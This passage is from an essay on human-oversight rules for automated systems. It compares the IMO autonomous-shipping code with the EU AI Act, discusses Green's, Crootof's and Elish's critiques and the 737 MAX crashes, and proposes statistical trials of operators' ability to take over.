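The practical contradiction, which is harder to remove, is that the drafters have allowed a technology that tends to make operators less ready to take over, and have dealt with this by requiring them to be ready. Because operation without human interaction has limits, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. Nobody can promise that, because every takeover carries some risk.

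Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a person has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. His most concrete example is rescue at sea. International law obliges a master to help people in distress, but a master ashore can do so only if the ship is designed to pick up survivors without a crew.

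### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice, and often can't tell the two apart. Second, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

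The first argument holds up well for rare failures and fast ones, but it is too sweeping as a general claim about operators. Green's evidence came largely from decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where a judge may never learn whether the decision was right. Pilots and reactor operators train for failures in simulators and usually see the results of their actions. The ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study suggests that people can oversee some systems when their work is arranged to let them.

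His second argument is harder to test, because it concerns what agencies would have done without the policy. Utah's reply to its medical licensing board about the AI prescribing pilot fits the pattern, because it relied on review by a physician, which the state planned to phase out. The case shows how human review can end an argument about a system before anyone has established how well the system works, though it does not show that the pilot was unsafe.

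Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove the person. The public would then have a say on whether to allow it. This moves the burden of proof from the overseer to the institution that wants the system.

### What is the person there to do?

One problem is that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that person should do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify nine roles that a person may play. They warn that a human and a machine working together may combine their weaknesses rather than their strengths.

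Four of the roles matter most for safety. The examples and tests in this table apply their distinction to cases from safety-critical industries.

| Role | Example | What would show that the person can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | A radiologist overrules a wrong AI grade | The share of the AI's errors that radiologists catch, and of its correct answers that they spoil |
| Acting as a backstop | A controller stops a driverless train | The time from the fault to a safe stop |
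| Slowing things down | An officer reviews a planned strike | Minutes per case, and whether doubtful strikes are in fact delayed |
| Being accountable | A physician's name appears on a prescription | Whether the physician could have prevented the error |

These roles can conflict. Delay is useful before a planned strike but dangerous when a person has to step in as a backstop. A person can fairly be held accountable only if they are involved enough in the decision, and in most cases the last stage of the Utah pilot would not involve the physician enough. Article 14 and the IMO code both mix correction and backstop without specifying which the overseer should prioritize, so a company could satisfy the wording with someone who performs one role well and the other badly.

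A rule can also require human oversight of the wrong decision. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority that used software to predict which older people were likely to fall. Members of the project team reminded one another that staff, not the software, decided each person's care after a telephone assessment. But the software influenced whom staff called, so their judgement during the calls could not help someone it had wrongly rated as low risk.

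### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that operators of automated systems may take the blame for accidents they had little control over. She compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Operators who absorb the blame protect the technology and the company behind it. Her cases included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

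The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a good test of her idea, because Boeing had counted on pilots to correct a failure of MCAS. In April 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the crews had not "completely" followed the procedures. The next month, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation.

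The Lion Air crew had the authority and the means to switch off the stabiliser's motor, but lacked the information to know they should. Besides the gap in their manual, the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on their aircraft. Boeing had known since 2017 that this warning was inactive on many 737 MAX aircraft. The Ethiopian crew knew to switch off the motor but could not turn the hand wheel.

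The pilots' actions still mattered, since another Lion Air crew had saved the same aircraft the day before. But that does not mean every crew can be expected to survive such a failure.

Blame later shifted from the crews toward Boeing. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged one of the two men, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The crews served as a crumple zone for blame for months rather than permanently, largely because flight recorders and several public inquiries revealed what they had faced. A nurse or the master of a remotely operated ship may not get an investigation of that quality.

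Elish drew on a handful of well-known accidents, so her work shows how the pattern arises but not how common it is. It also suggests that records protect operators as well as expose them. The IMO code calls for ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what people and software did. Under the AI Act, organisations must generally keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months.

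### The case for a named person

Defenders of these rules fear that without them, nobody will be held responsible when something goes wrong. An autonomous ship may involve an owner, a software company, a communications provider and a remote operations centre, and each can blame the others after a collision. According to Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, maritime lawyers were prominent among those who argued for a human master on every ship, even one commanded from shore. A named master can also help prevent accidents by refusing to sail.

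The trade publication gCaptain adds that the master must be able to intervene, not merely appear in a document, and calls this "a hard condition". The phrase overstates the force of a voluntary code, but it fairly describes what the drafters wanted. Neves da Luz points out that the code covers who is responsible for operating the ship safely and leaves civil and criminal liability to other laws.

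This answers the worry about empty responsibility better than it answers Elish's objection. Naming a person is useful when the law also holds them responsible only for what they could control and holds the company responsible for the rest. Otherwise, a company can meet its duty by hiring someone to take the blame.

### How the two rules compare with the conditions of control

The table compares both rules with the five conditions an operator needs. For the AI Act, "required" means binding for the systems the Act covers. For the IMO code, which is voluntary, it means recommended.

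| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | IMO code |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Required: the overseer must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies | Required: accurate, timely and sufficient information, with as few alerts as possible |
| Understanding | Required: the system's limits, its output and automation bias | Required: operators should understand the output, and the software should be explainable |
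| Time | Assumed: no minimum time and no limit on workload | Required in words ("ample time"), but with no figure |
| Skill | Partly required: competence and training to oversee, but not the ability to do the task without the machine | Required: seafarers' qualifications, extra training and a demonstration of capacity, but no set amount of practice at taking over |
| Authority and means | Required: power to disregard, override and stop | Required: the master's overriding authority and an independent override |
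| Measured result | For the machine's accuracy, but not for the overseer's performance | Testing of the system and evaluation of operators, but no pass mark for a takeover |

The IMO code is the voluntary one of the two, but its written requirements are stronger, mainly because it covers a single industry with a long tradition of watchkeeping and licences.

The last row matters most. Under the AI Act, developers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and declare its accuracy. A developer could therefore have to report that its software finds 87% of cases of a disease, while nobody has to check whether the clinician catches any of the 13% it misses.

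### Could a rule demand proof?

Regulators in other areas already require companies to measure how people perform. Before an airliner with more than 44 seats can enter service, its manufacturer must show that everyone can leave it within 90 seconds using no more than half of the exits, normally in a trial with volunteers. NuScale tested crews in a simulator before the US nuclear regulator accepted its plan for smaller crews.

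A similar duty for overseers would not need the impossible amounts of testing that a failure rate of one in a billion hours does. Suppose that a regulator wants 95% confidence that operators handle at least 90% of realistic failures in time. If they really handled only 90%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, so the test needs:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

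Twenty-nine trials without a miss would be enough, or 46 with one miss. A standard of 99% would require 299 trials without a miss. A company could spread these over its crews during training it already has to provide. The trials should cover different people and different faults, because 29 trials with one expert crew would be weak evidence of how other crews perform on other faults.

Such a test has two weaknesses. Operators who know a failure is coming watch more carefully than they would on a quiet night, just as volunteers in an evacuation trial are ready to leave their seats. Some failures should therefore occur without warning during long, uneventful simulator sessions. The test also covers only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. Even so, a company that cannot pass a test it has prepared for should not rely on its operators in an emergency.

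Shipping has the best opportunity to try this because IMO plans a trial phase before making its code compulsory. Neves da Luz proposes using that phase to test failing communications, competing alerts from several ships, handovers between control centres and attempted overrides under time pressure. He would study near misses and failed interventions as well as counting voyages that ended safely.

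The timetable may make control harder to secure. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the deadline for adopting a compulsory code and January 2032 for its entry into force. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) says the working group ran out of time to discuss how the trial phase would work and postponed the discussion until a December meeting. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. A four-year delay would be worthwhile if governments used it to find out how often remote operators manage to take over and how long they take to do so.
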